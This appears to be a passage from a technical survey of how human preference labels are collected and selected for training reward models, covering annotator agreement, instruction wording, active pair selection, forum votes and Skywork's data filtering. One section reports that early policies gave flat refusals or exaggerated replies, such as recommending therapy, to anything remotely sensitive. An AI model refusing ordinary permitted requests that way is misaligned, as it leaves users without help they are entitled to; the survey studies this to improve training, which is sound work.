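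Discussion also takes at least twice as much labour. If these figures are comparable to ordinary agreement rates, the noise formula implies that the rise from 79.1% to 90.3% makes a label worth about 1.4 times as much. For training data, having two people label different pairs separately would therefore be a better use of that labour. Luo and colleagues used discussion to build a benchmark, where the extra reliability more easily justifies the work. Image edits may also suit this method unusually well, since one person can point to a distortion and the other can see it. If two people discuss whether a reply is too formal, the more forceful one could simply get their way.

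### Can a team pick better workers?

The OpenAI and Anthropic projects provide little evidence that selecting workers improves a preference model. Paying for performance may not help much either, since *Bias in the Loop* found that offering bonuses to the best annotators made no meaningful difference to the results.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that the usual check on workers' quality, comparing their choices with an expert's, performs poorly for preferences because a worker who disagrees with the expert may be careless or may legitimately have different tastes. The paper proposes checking whether each worker's own choices are consistent instead, and shows that this can identify poor workers more efficiently.

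Self-consistency is a good test for random clicking, but a worker who always picks the more confident answer would pass it. An expert check on questions with known answers would catch that worker. A sensible protocol would use both, repeating questions about taste and planting a few errors in questions about facts. Some of the planted errors should be in fluent, assertive answers, since attentive people miss those.

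### Better measurement, or a different question?

Instructions can raise agreement either by helping labellers express what they already want or by telling them what to want. It is hard to tell which has happened when labellers compare an AI assistant's responses, because nobody knows what they would choose under ideal conditions.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, avoided this problem with a simple game in which they set the values themselves. A delivery vehicle moves around a grid, losing a point for each move and gaining one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these values, then compared pairs of short paths.

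People can compare two driving paths in at least two reasonable ways: by the points each path earns or by how good the driver's decisions were. A path that collects a coin while heading away from the destination can earn more points than one that heads straight for the destination but hasn't arrived yet, although the second shows better driving. Training a preference model requires assuming that people use one of these rules. If they use the other, the model will be trained on a wrong interpretation of their choices.

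The researchers tried to get people to choose according to each rule. They displayed the relevant number beside each path, taught people to calculate it, or changed the question. Instead of the neutral "Which path do you prefer?", they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".

| Change to the protocol | People in each group | Toward counting points | Toward judging decisions |
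|---|---|---|---|
| Display the relevant number | 39 to 43 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Teach people the rule | 10 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Teach it in one game, then use another | 10 | Clear shift | No shift |
| Change the question | 9 | Small shift | Slight shift, could be chance |

Displaying the number worked even though the researchers never told people to use it. But a real developer couldn't do this, because calculating the number requires already knowing what people value. Teaching people is practical but can tire them. The researchers suspect that people who learned to judge decisions in one game were too fatigued to apply the method in the next, and these participants reported more trouble concentrating.

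Rewording the question is the easiest change to make, but its effects are the hardest to predict. In a version of the game with random events, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to use a third rule, judging paths by how much they improved the vehicle's prospects. The only statistically significant shift was toward judging decisions, which the researchers hadn't intended.

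Since the point values never changed, these protocols altered how people answered, not what they were supposed to value. In most cases, models trained on the resulting choices also recovered the values better, as measured by how often a vehicle following the recovered values drove almost perfectly. The exception was teaching people to count points, which made their choices fit the assumed formula much better but made the models trained on those choices do worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to limits on what that kind of comparison can reveal about the values. So if choices fit the Bradley-Terry model better after a change of instructions, a developer can't assume that the preference model has improved.

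The two rules make the same prediction when people compare single responses, so these interventions have little direct use for ordinary chat data. They may matter more for agents that take many steps, where a labeller could reward either a good result or a good decision.

Wording also matters for chat. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may read "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as practical. Each could give the same answers every time, so repeating the questions wouldn't reveal the problem. A clearer definition would improve the measurement in this case.

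Other instructions change what the labels measure. The Skywork researchers acknowledge that their annotators follow a guideline for each pair instead of giving their own preferences, and that this may miss minority views. A guideline that ranks accuracy above warmth will make annotators agree more often, even if half of them would have preferred the warmer reply. Tools are easier to defend, because learning that a web address is fake doesn't override an annotator's values, and most people would want to know.

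A developer may reasonably want labels that follow its own standard, as OpenAI did for its summaries. But if the aim is to predict what users like, the developer needs to test the guidance on people who haven't seen it. It could train one preference model on labels from workers given the guidance and another on labels from workers without it, then check which better predicts the choices of new users who have time to verify the answers. If the guided model does better only on test labels from guided workers, it has mostly learned the developer's opinion.

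### Does a better protocol make the curve steeper?

OpenAI's closely trained summarization labellers agreed with researchers more often than Anthropic's lightly guided crowdworkers did. The training may not explain the difference, because the tasks were different and OpenAI kept only workers who agreed with its researchers often enough. That selection would raise the agreement rate even if the training had no effect.

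The two projects gained almost the same accuracy from each doubling of the data, which is weak evidence that training workers closely doesn't increase that gain. But the difference in tasks could easily hide an effect, since the gain on summaries might have been smaller with less careful labels.

Comparisons between whole datasets have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues report that 70-billion-parameter preference models trained on Anthropic's data, or on two other human-labelled sets, scored no higher than 60% on RewardBench's harder chat questions. The same kind of model trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. They attribute the gap to noisy labels in the older datasets. But the datasets also contain different prompts, and responses from different models, so the labelling protocol can't account for the whole gap.

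The closest thing to a test of slope comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, whose researchers tracked benchmark scores over eight rounds of adding data.

| How the researchers filtered the data | Score at the start | Score after eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| AI models alone | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| AI models and people | 71.0 | 79.0 |

The last two methods started level and ended 4.8 points apart, which is consistent with one improving faster as data grows. But only one of them used human judgments, so the gap doesn't show the effect of instructing people differently. The filters also kept different numbers of pairs, so the table doesn't show the gain per doubling of the data.

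In the delivery game, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues varied both the protocol and the number of comparisons. When participants could see each path's points, the models trained on their choices produced near-perfect driving more often at every dataset size except the largest, where the control group's data did equally well. Showing the points seems to have given the models an early advantage rather than made them improve faster as data grew. However, the measure can't go above 100%, so results from two protocols can meet near that limit even if one protocol is still better.

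Theory doesn't settle this either. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* predicts that having people choose from more responses helps less as labels accumulate, but the benefit of checking responses more carefully may not shrink in the same way. The machine-translation experiments described earlier suggest that removing systematic errors can make models improve faster as data grows. If workers' trust in confident answers is such an error, tools that correct it could become more valuable as the dataset grows.

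No published study seems to have compared two human labelling protocols for language models at several dataset sizes, so it is unclear whether the protocol affects how much accuracy improves with each doubling of the data. A team could test this by having separate groups label the same 80,000 pairs, one with search tools and one without, and training preference models on 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 of each group's labels. If the tools raised the gain per doubling from 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points, their advantage would grow by 2 points over the four doublings. A test set of about 5,000 carefully checked pairs should be large enough to detect that difference. At Skywork's prices, the labels would cost between $16,000 and $112,000.

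## Which pairs of responses should be sent for labelling?

The most useful pairs to label are those in which one response is somewhat better than the other, though researchers disagree about how large the difference should be. If one response is much better, nearly everyone picks it, so the label is reliable but adds little that a preference model couldn't have predicted. If the two are almost equally good, the label could add more information, but it is close to random.

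### How different should the two responses be?

Sun and colleagues model the chance that a labeller picks the better response as a logistic function of the labeller's skill times the gap in true quality. If quality follows a normal distribution, the share of correct labels depends only on skill squared times the variance in quality, so doubling the variance helps as much as making labellers 41% more skilled. As skill squared times variance rises from 1 to 2, 4 and 10, the share of correct labels rises from 67.5% to 72.5%, 77.8% and 84.3%. These percentages fit the formula if the variance is that of the gap between two responses. Sun and colleagues define it as the variance of single responses, which would already give 72.5% at a value of 1.

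A correct label can still be uninformative. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, measure the value of a label by its Fisher information, a statistical measure of how precisely the data pin down a model's weights. If two responses differ in a single feature, and a share *p* of people choose the better one, the information in one label is:

(difference in the feature)² × *p*(1 − *p*)

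A larger difference increases the first term but shrinks the second, because people agree more often. In the Bradley-Terry model, the two effects balance at a score gap of 2.4.

| Share of people choosing the better response | Score gap | Information in one label, compared with the best pair |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.2 | 2% |
| 73% | 1.0 | 45% |
| 88% | 2.0 | 96% |
| 92% | 2.4 | 100% |
| 98% | 4.0 | 64% |
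| 99.9% | 7.0 | 10% |

On this measure, the best pairs are fairly easy ones, and near-ties are almost useless. But real responses differ in many features at once, and the differences can cancel out. If one answer is more accurate and the other is warmer, people may split evenly, yet each label helps to show how much accuracy people would give up for warmth. People also split evenly between two nearly identical answers, but those labels provide almost no information. A developer who selects pairs only because their scores are similar will collect both kinds.

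### Comparing answers to different prompts

One way to get larger differences is to compare responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues prove that, under fairly general assumptions, such pairs differ more in quality on average than pairs that share a prompt, so labellers should get more of them right. They tested this with 40,000 simulated comparisons of responses to Anthropic's prompts, using a gold model as the labeller. Preference models trained on comparisons across prompts were better at picking the best of 500 responses to a new prompt.

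Comparing responses across prompts helped most when the responses to the same prompt were similar in quality. Sun and colleagues generated ten responses to each prompt and made one dataset from the two middle-ranked responses and another from the best and worst. Same-prompt comparisons of the middle-ranked responses often failed to produce a useful preference model, and comparing across prompts helped a great deal. It helped much less with the best and worst responses. Randomly picked pairs were about as close in quality as the middle-ranked ones, so ordinary datasets may contain many pairs that are too similar.

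Comparing responses to different prompts may be much harder for people than for a gold model. A gold model can score a poem and a tax explanation on one scale, but it is unclear what a person should mean by calling one better. If average quality varies as much between prompts as between responses to the same prompt, comparing across prompts doubles the combined factor, which would raise correct labels from 67.5% to 72.5%. That gain would disappear if the unfamiliar task made labellers 29% less skilled. Generating more varied responses to the same prompt, for example by using several models, seems a safer way to get the same benefit.

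### Pairs written by better models

The models that write the responses also determine which differences a preference model can learn. Bai and colleagues found lower accuracy on pairs of high-scoring responses. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, which pushes the policy toward high scores, where the preference model has the least training data.

To solve this, they kept collecting comparisons from improved policies, which they call iterated online training. Roughly every week, they trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and retrained the preference models and policies on the enlarged dataset. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so they deployed several versions at once to keep some variety in the pairs.

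The new data filled in the upper range of scores and was harder to predict. The final preference model, trained on all the data, was 74% accurate on comparisons from the original model, 70% on those where an earlier preference model had picked the best of several candidates, and 67% on those from the RLHF policies.

The assistant trained with online data was clearly better, but its training had also used about 20% more comparisons and better settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment. They trained one preference model on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the original model, and another on the same number split equally among all three sources. They then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each preference model, using identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose preference model was trained on the mixture.

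This is good evidence that the source of the pairs matters as well as their number. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from the RLHF policies, because another third of the mixture came from picking the best of several candidates. Better labelling could also have contributed, since Bai and colleagues think their workers probably improved during the project. The experiment compared assistants, so it doesn't show which preference model was more accurate. On held-out comparisons from the original model, the preference model trained only on that model's responses might well have been more accurate.

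### What the "more harmful" question left out

Anthropic's red-teaming data had the opposite problem, with many bad responses and few very good ones. Each conversation continued from the more harmful response, so after the first turn the data rarely included thoughtful replies to harmful requests. A preference model could learn from these comparisons what to avoid, but little about what a good response would be.

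A flat refusal alone earned a high score on these prompts. Bai and colleagues point out that a model only has to recognize a harmful request to reply "I can't answer that," which is easier to learn than being helpful. Earlier in the project, many of their policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The policies' harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the comparison data, but their helpfulness scores could still rise.

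Bai and colleagues wanted what they call a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the user out of it. More data of the same kind would not have helped much, because a preference model can't learn to reward replies that rarely appear in the data. They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

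Having workers choose the better response, as Bai and colleagues recommend, would not be enough by itself. With only two responses, choosing the more harmful one already identifies the less harmful one, so the main loss came from which response continued the conversation and which models wrote the responses. Nearly all the red-teaming comparisons used Anthropic's earliest model. In early trials, workers who were trying to provoke harmful behaviour also sometimes found it confusing to pick the least harmful response, and made mistakes. A team could have one group write the attacks and another judge the responses.

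### Letting the preference model choose the pairs

Developers can also use a partly trained preference model to decide what people label next. Researchers call this active learning, and Shen, Sun and Ton describe it as a loop:

1. Generate responses to a batch of prompts and list the possible pairs.
2. Score the unlabelled pairs by how much the current model should learn from them.
3. Send the highest-scoring pairs to labellers.
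4. Add the new labels to the dataset, retrain the model and start again.

Researchers disagree about the rule in step 2. Shen, Sun and Ton compared eight rules on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. In each round they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, which gives 22,500 possible same-prompt pairs, and selected between 125 and 1,000 for labelling. Their preferred rule, D-optimal design, comes from the classical statistics of experiments. It chooses the batch of pairs that are most informative together, as measured by the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. A second pair that tests the same difference as the first adds little information, so the rule favours pairs that test different things. The entropy rule instead chooses the pairs for which the model's prediction is closest to 50–50, and can fill a batch with near-duplicates.

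D-optimal design gave more accurate rankings and more stable results than the other rules for the same number of labels. It also worked better with smaller batches, because the selection of pairs could be updated more often. Retraining took only a few minutes because Shen, Sun and Ton trained a small network on fixed features from a language model. Their method relies on those features already capturing what people care about. If the features don't encode whether a citation is real, for example, the rule can't select pairs that differ in that way.

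In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) favour the simpler rule of labelling the pairs with the smallest predicted gap. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains an assistant on comparisons without a separate preference model. The assistant's own probabilities give each response an implicit score. Each prompt had eight responses, which gave 28 pairs to choose from. Assistants trained on the smallest gaps did better than those trained on random pairs, and those trained on the largest gaps did worst. Over three rounds of training, the assistant trained on the smallest gaps kept improving, while the one trained on random pairs improved at first and then declined.

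They also tested how to spread the budget over the three rounds. They recommend using more of it early, so that a better assistant writes the responses for later rounds. The evidence for this is thin. Two automatic judges compared each assistant's answers with GPT-4's.

| How the prompts were divided among the rounds | Win rate, gold model as judge | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, then 10,000, then 15,000 | 19.1% | 12.1% |
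| 10,000 in each | 19.6% | 13.1% |
| 15,000, then 10,000, then 5,000 | 19.4% | 13.5% |

The two judges disagree about whether it is better to collect most labels early or spread them evenly, and the gaps are too small for a test of about 800 prompts to settle the question. Both ranked collecting most labels late as the worst option. Bai and colleagues' results suggest a reason not to collect too many early, since the assistant soon becomes better than the responses in the first batches.

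Two years later, a larger study, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), reached the opposite conclusion about quality gaps. It generated responses with 30 language models and predicted their quality with a group of small networks, treating disagreement between the networks as uncertainty. It introduced two rules designed to select pairs that differ greatly in quality. The first draws two plausible sets of scores at random and pairs the top response from one set with the bottom response from the other. The second picks the pair with the largest plausible gap. Datasets built with these rules matched or beat those built with fixed rules, using as little as a sixth of the labelled data. If accuracy rises by one point each time the data doubles, needing a sixth of the data is equivalent to gaining about 2.6 points.

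The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because Yang and colleagues' predicted gaps were a poor guide to real ones. The assistant's implicit scores matched the gold model's choice on only 63% of the pairs with the largest predicted gaps and 55% of those with the smallest. Their rule may therefore have worked by avoiding pairs on which the assistant was overconfident. Melikidze and colleagues used responses from models of very different ability, so large predicted gaps were more likely to be real. Their method also distinguishes close calls predicted because people are divided from those predicted because the model hasn't yet learned what people prefer. More labels help mainly in the second case.

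### Does choosing pairs beat picking them at random?

All these experiments used AI models as labellers. This matters most for close pairs, which people label less consistently than a gold model that always marks the higher-scoring response. Yang and colleagues also counted every pair as the same amount of work, although they acknowledge that some are harder for people to judge. A rule that selects hard pairs could reduce the number of labels without reducing the hours of work.

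Random selection can perform about as well as active selection, even with AI labellers. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained assistants with up to 7 billion parameters, collecting new comparisons as the assistants improved. Their active method picked the prompts on which the assistant was least certain, then the pairs with the largest implicit score gap. It had no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that an assistant's current responses are already so relevant to its training that a random sample is good enough.

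The active method did prevent some failures. When the smaller Gemma-2B model was trained for harmlessness on random pairs, its average score on general tests fell by about 10 points, and results varied widely between runs. With active selection, the score barely changed. The benefit was much smaller for the other models.

Oh and colleagues tested a rule that favours large implicit gaps, the choice that performed worst in Yang and colleagues' tests, so their result is weak evidence against D-optimal design. The extra computing time would also matter less to a team that pays people for every label. But the one test with real people also found no benefit from active selection. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) applied several methods to crowdworkers' judgments of simulated control tasks, and none of the active versions did better than the same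 method with random pairs. None of the methods predicted these labels well, so the test may have been too hard to show a difference, and judging control tasks is very different from judging text.

A team can test a selection rule without collecting new labels by hiding the labels in an existing dataset and revealing only those the rule selects. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses a similar design, drawing batches of 50 from a pool of Anthropic's pairs and repeating the process with 50 random splits. This kind of test probably understates the value of selection, because the rule can select only from existing pairs. Whatever rule a team adopts, it should keep a random sample of pairs for testing. Selected pairs are harder or easier than usual by design, so accuracy on them is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary requests.

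### More prompts or more responses?

For the same number of training examples, Hou and colleagues' models learned more from new mathematics questions than from extra solutions to old ones. But people can often judge an extra response faster than a new pair, because they have already read the prompt. Ranking three responses gives at most 2.6 bits of information, against 1 bit for choosing between two. If reading the responses takes most of the time, three-way rankings give up to 1.7 times as much information as pairs for the same work, but cover a third fewer prompts. Three-way rankings make most sense when the prompt is long, as when people compare summaries of a report.

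*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes a dataset of 150,000 prompts, each with three ranked responses. Most of the prompts came from public datasets that already had two responses, and the researchers added a third from a leading model such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1. This adds high-quality responses, which older datasets lack.

Some evidence favours using more responses per prompt in test sets. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how well a preference model's test results predicted the quality of the policy trained with it. With a fixed total number of responses, having more per prompt generally gave better predictions. But sorting many responses takes many comparisons. When they fixed the number of simulated comparisons instead, the advantage faded quickly when that number was small, and with reinforcement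 learning there was no significant advantage.

Responses to the same prompt can also share text. In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a tree of responses to each prompt. The model wrote different continuations at each branching point, so two responses may be identical for several sentences before they diverge. GPT-4 labelled about 20,000 pairs for each of three tasks, and Qiu and colleagues compared the results with those from the same number of pairs of independently written responses.

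| Task | Win rate of the policy trained with tree-structured pairs | Change in text to read per response, without the shared opening |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 74% | −26% |
| School mathematics | 63% | −25% |
| Summaries of dialogues | 58% | −1% |

The shared opening may help by narrowing down what caused the preference. If two answers differ only in their last paragraph, the preference must be due to that paragraph. Two responses can share most of their words and still differ in something important, so this can be consistent with the advice to compare very different responses.

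Qiu and colleagues' theory predicts that trees do better than independent responses only when the task is highly varied and labels are scarce. Otherwise, it predicts that the two methods are about equal or that independent responses are better. The large gain on open-ended conversation fits this prediction, but GPT-4 both labelled the pairs and judged the policies, so people might not see the same improvement. The reduction in reading time also depends on labellers ignoring the opening they have already read, which is harder when the ending contradicts it.

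## Can forum votes or AI labels take the place of human comparisons?

Forum votes and AI labels can replace many human comparisons when one answer is demonstrably better, for example because the other contains a mistake. They predict people's tastes less well, and the strongest results come from combining them with a smaller set of human labels. Their main attraction is price. Forum users have already voted on millions of answers for free, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* estimates that an AI label costs a tenth to a hundredth as much as a label that a person has fully checked.

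### Training on votes first

Askell and colleagues trained their preference models on millions of pairs from public websites before using any scarce human comparisons. They call this stage preference model pretraining. The pairs came from Stack Exchange (a network of question-and-answer sites), Reddit, and Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia pairs, the worse version of a page was one that editors had quickly reverted as suspected vandalism.

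The researchers then fine-tuned these models on small datasets and compared them with models that had skipped the extra stage. With 500 fine-tuning pairs, the extra stage clearly helped networks with more than about a billion parameters but not smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped the large networks, but less. The benefit appeared even when the public pairs had little in common with the final task.

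The format of the public pairs also affected accuracy. In the ranked format, the model learned to score the more popular post above the less popular one. In the binary format, it judged each post separately. The researchers attached the word "GOOD" or "BAD" to each post and trained the model to score the correct label above the wrong one, so each original pair gave two new ones. After fine-tuning on 500 pairs, models that started with the binary format were 5 percentage points more accurate on average than those that started with the ranked format. After 5,000 pairs, the lead was 2 points.

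This surprised some of the researchers, since preference models are meant to rank. They suspect that training on rankings teaches the model a detailed scale for forum posts, which it has to unlearn when people judge something else by different standards. Training it to tell good from bad would leave a looser scale that is easier to adjust. An experiment with synthetic data supported this explanation. The shrinking lead also supports it, because a model trained on more comparisons has more chance to unlearn the old scale.

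These averages cover seven tasks, and only one, choosing between summaries, resembles the comparisons crowdworkers make. Five are sets of ethics questions, and the other involves choosing the most sensible continuation of a description. The results are therefore better evidence that a model learns general judgment from votes than that it learns to predict crowdworkers' choices.

### What 15 million votes taught

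*WorldPM* tested whether preference models keep improving as they are trained on more forum votes. Alibaba's Qwen team built about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, each with two replies to the same post. They labelled the reply with more upvotes minus downvotes as the winner, counting acceptance by the original poster as one extra upvote. They then trained models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters on these pairs.

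Before the large runs, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter network on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites and tested how well it predicted the choices of Arena's users. Training on Stack Exchange gave 62.8% accuracy, compared with 60.2% for Quora and 55.1% for Reddit. The team later trained the same kind of network on three existing preference datasets, so the results can be roughly compared.

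| Training data | Pairs | Accuracy on Arena users' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange votes | 800,000 | 62.8% |
| HelpSteer2, labelled by trained annotators | About 7,000 | 62.1% |
| UltraFeedback, labelled by AI | About 100,000 | 60.9% |
| RLHFlow, a large public collection | About 800,000 | 65.5% |

Training on about 7,000 careful human labels therefore gave nearly the same accuracy as training on 800,000 pairs of forum votes, which is more than 100 pairs for each label. The true ratio may be lower, because accuracy on this kind of test levels off early and fewer votes might have done as well. For a developer who can download the votes, 100 pairs still cost less than one careful human label.

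What more votes did beyond that point depended on the test. The table shows how the loss changed.

| Kind of test | What the model has to do | Effect of adding votes |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | Reject answers with inserted errors, or answers that are off topic or incomplete | Loss fell as a power law for all three networks |
| Right answers | Pick the correct answer in mathematics, coding, science and similar tasks | Loss fell on every test for the largest network, on two for the middle one and on none for the smallest |
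| Subjective choices | Predict the choices of Arena users, HelpSteer2's annotators or GPT-4 | Loss soon levelled off or rose |

### Why didn't more votes help with subjective choices?

The Qwen team's explanation is mainly about style. They split held-out Stack Exchange pairs by whether the longer or the shorter answer had won. Very early in training, the model was already 82% accurate where the longer answer had won but only 57% accurate where the shorter one had. Accuracy on the first group then stayed roughly level, while accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the number of training pairs. The model had quickly learned that longer answers usually win, and it learned the exceptions more slowly.

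As a result, the model's preference for long answers weakened. If Arena's users favour long, heavily formatted answers more than the model's scores now do, the model will predict their choices less accurately even as it gets better at judging content.

To test this, the team combined each model's score gap with the differences in length and formatting, using the weights that best fit each test set. If a model's scores no longer depended on length, that would then not lower its measured accuracy. With this adjustment, the largest network beat the middle one on the human choices and nearly caught up on GPT-4's, which shows that style had been hiding some of the benefit of a larger network.

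But the adjustment did not make the loss fall as votes were added, which the team calls an open question. The style explanation fits HelpSteer2 particularly poorly, because adjusting for style hardly changed the results on that dataset, yet more votes did not help there either. Overconfidence can also raise a model's loss without making it less accurate, but it is an unlikely cause here because the adjustment rescaled the scores to fit each test.

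A simpler explanation is that Stack Exchange votes measure something other than what people want from a chat assistant. Many voters on a technical site presumably care most about whether an answer solves the problem. Answers posted early also have longer to collect votes, whatever their quality. A model trained on these votes should learn to spot mistakes, as it did, but learn little about tone or how much detail people like.

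One of the team's own results fits this reading. A network trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics site predicted Arena users' choices as well as one trained on all the sites (62.9% against 62.8%). The team concludes that preferences carry over from one subject to another. But you would also expect this result if a model mostly learns from votes that good answers are correct and complete, which it learns early and can learn from any technical site.

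The team argues against treating surprising votes as noise, partly because of an experiment in which they sorted votes using an existing preference model. A network trained only on votes that contradicted that model correctly predicted just 37% to 38% of Arena users' choices, well below chance. They take this as a sign that the contrary votes reflect real preferences. However, random votes sorted this way would produce the same result, because keeping only the votes that contradict a model reproduces that model's preferences in reverse.

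To test whether forum votes can replace human comparisons, researchers could ask crowdworkers to compare pairs of forum answers without seeing the votes. If the workers agreed with the votes about as often as they agreed with one another, votes and comparisons would be measuring much the same thing. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) used a similar format, in which 100 students compared real answers from a discussion platform with AI-written ones. The students said which answer they would "like or endorse" and, separately, which looked more human.

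Whether a model seems to improve with more votes can depend on the judge's instructions. The Qwen team had preference models pick the best of 256 responses, then graded the picks on two standard tests that use AI judges. On Arena-Hard, where the judge is instructed to value concise answers, the largest model's picks kept improving until about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, where the judge is asked only for the best output from a human perspective, they were best after 600,000 pairs.

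### What votes add to human labels

Forum votes are more useful for initial training than as a complete replacement for human comparisons. The Qwen team fine-tuned networks on HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback and RLHFlow, with and without first training them on the 15 million votes. The table shows the largest network's gains from this initial training, in percentage points, after adjusting for style.

| Test | Gain with 7,000 pairs | Gain with 100,000 pairs | Gain with 800,000 pairs |
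|---|---|---|---|
| Arena users' choices | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Helpfulness, as labelled by GPT-4 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Mathematics | 7.2 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| Coding | 8.3 | 4.4 | 0.1 |
| Well-written but wrong answers | 6.6 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness | 0.9 | −1.1 | −0.5 |

The gains from training on forum votes first mostly shrink as the fine-tuning dataset grows, much as Askell and colleagues found. A model fine-tuned on HelpSteer2 predicted Arena users' choices with 64.8% accuracy, which rose to 66.7% when the model was trained on votes first. A model fine-tuned on RLHFlow's 800,000 pairs without votes reached 68.1%, so the votes closed more than half of the gap between HelpSteer2 and a dataset over 100 times larger. The datasets also differ in quality, so this is only a rough guide to how many labels a team could save.

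The Qwen team acknowledges that the largest gains are in mathematics and coding, where developers can often check answers automatically and have less need for a preference model. For subjective questions, the team expects more progress from better ways of collecting labels than from more votes.

### How Skywork combined people and AI

The 40 million pairs collected for *Skywork-Reward-V2* came from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of them contained AI-written prompts or responses, and many of the labels also came from AI. The researchers used human labels to decide which pairs to trust, and kept 26 million.

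In the first stage, they worked through just under a million pairs in eight rounds. People checked some labels, called gold, and AI models supplied others, called silver. Each round had these steps:

1. Train a preference model on the silver labels and test it on the gold ones.
2. For each gold pair, look for similar pairs in the unchecked pool. Take up to eight if the model chose the wrong response, and fewer if it was right and confident. A correct prediction made with 90% confidence brings in only one new pair.
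3. Have several AI models label the new pairs, after showing them similar pairs that people have already labelled.
4. Add the new labels to the old ones and start again.

Under the rule in the second step, most of the labelling goes to the kinds of request the preference model gets wrong. The third step gives the AI judges examples of how people settled similar cases.

The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human involvement. The researchers trained a separate preference model on gold labels only. They kept a pair if its original label agreed with this model and with either the AI judges or the best preference model from the first stage. They also tried reversing the labels on discarded pairs. Adding these reversed pairs to the training data raised the average score of their best model, which has 8 billion parameters, from 85.8 to 88.6 on seven benchmarks.

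To check the filter, people judged random samples of its decisions. They agreed with 86% of the labels it had kept and 92% of those it had reversed. When the researchers filtered with two of their older preference models instead, the figures were 71% and 60%. The filter therefore seems to have learned something from the human labels that the older models had not.

All this took relatively little human labelling. The researchers say people fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, less than 2% of the final dataset. The true number may be much lower, since a typical rate of 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over nine months gives only about 80,000 to 120,000.

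AI judges working alone achieved much less. In an experiment on the first round, using them to filter new pairs raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be due to chance. Showing them similar human-labelled pairs added another 0.9 points. The judges in the early rounds included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models would probably do better, at least where they can check the answer.

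### Did size or filtering matter more?

The Skywork researchers used an early version of the dataset, with 16 million pairs, to test the effect of adding data. When they added 12 million unfiltered pairs, the preference model did not improve on the starting model. When they added filtered pairs, scores kept rising, and they rose most in the second stage, which added the most data. A model trained on nearly all the popular public datasets combined averaged 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset.

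This is consistent with the steady gains other teams measured with human labels. Those teams collected new comparisons in much the same way as the earlier ones, whereas public datasets can follow conflicting standards or contain many wrong labels.

After training on only about 290,000 filtered pairs, or 1.8% of the 16 million, an 8-billion-parameter network had already passed the previous best open preference model, which has 70 billion parameters. A team couldn't get the same result with just any 290,000 labels, because these pairs had been through the whole filtering process, which required the human labels, the AI judges and several rounds of training.

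The model kept improving beyond that point. On the six benchmarks, the older 70-billion-parameter model averages 73.3, and Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model trained on the full 26 million pairs averages 86.1. Going from 290,000 pairs to 26 million is about six and a half doublings, so each doubling added up to two points on average. Some of that gain may have come from better filtering in the final version, and benchmark scores are not the same as accuracy on held-out comparisons. Even so, adding well-filtered data seems to keep improving the model far beyond the size of most human-labelled datasets.

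The improvement extended to subjective choices, where more forum votes had not helped. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model predicted 77.3% of Arena users' choices, compared with 62.2% for an earlier Skywork model built from a network of the same size and family. This suggests that more data can improve predictions of subjective choices. The result also depends on the starting network, since a Qwen network of similar size trained on the same pairs reached only 70.6%.

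The trained model could also predict tastes better than the AI judges that had labelled much of its data. The combined verdicts of all the judges predicted 75.7% of Arena users' choices, while the version of the model also trained on the reversed pairs predicted 79.8%. On a benchmark of questions with verifiable answers, the judges did better, scoring 89.6% against the model's 87.2%.

### Replacing examples with written criteria

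Another way to save labels is to turn a few of them into explicit rules. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) start with pairs whose winner is known. A large AI model examines both responses, quoting the passages that support its judgments, and writes a short list of criteria that explain the choice. The researchers keep the list only if an AI judge that follows it picks the right winner. They then use these lists to train a smaller model to write criteria for new pairs.

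In one example, the prompt asks for an executive summary of a marketing company's website. One response is a complete paragraph, and the other is a long report with headings and lists that stops mid-sentence. Without criteria, the judge chose the report and praised it for being comprehensive. When given criteria that required a complete answer without unrequested headings, the judge chose the paragraph.

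An ordinary 8-billion-parameter language model averaged 76.4% on three benchmarks when it judged without criteria. It averaged 79.0% with criteria that a model wrote in one step, without first examining the responses in detail, and 85.8% with the full method.

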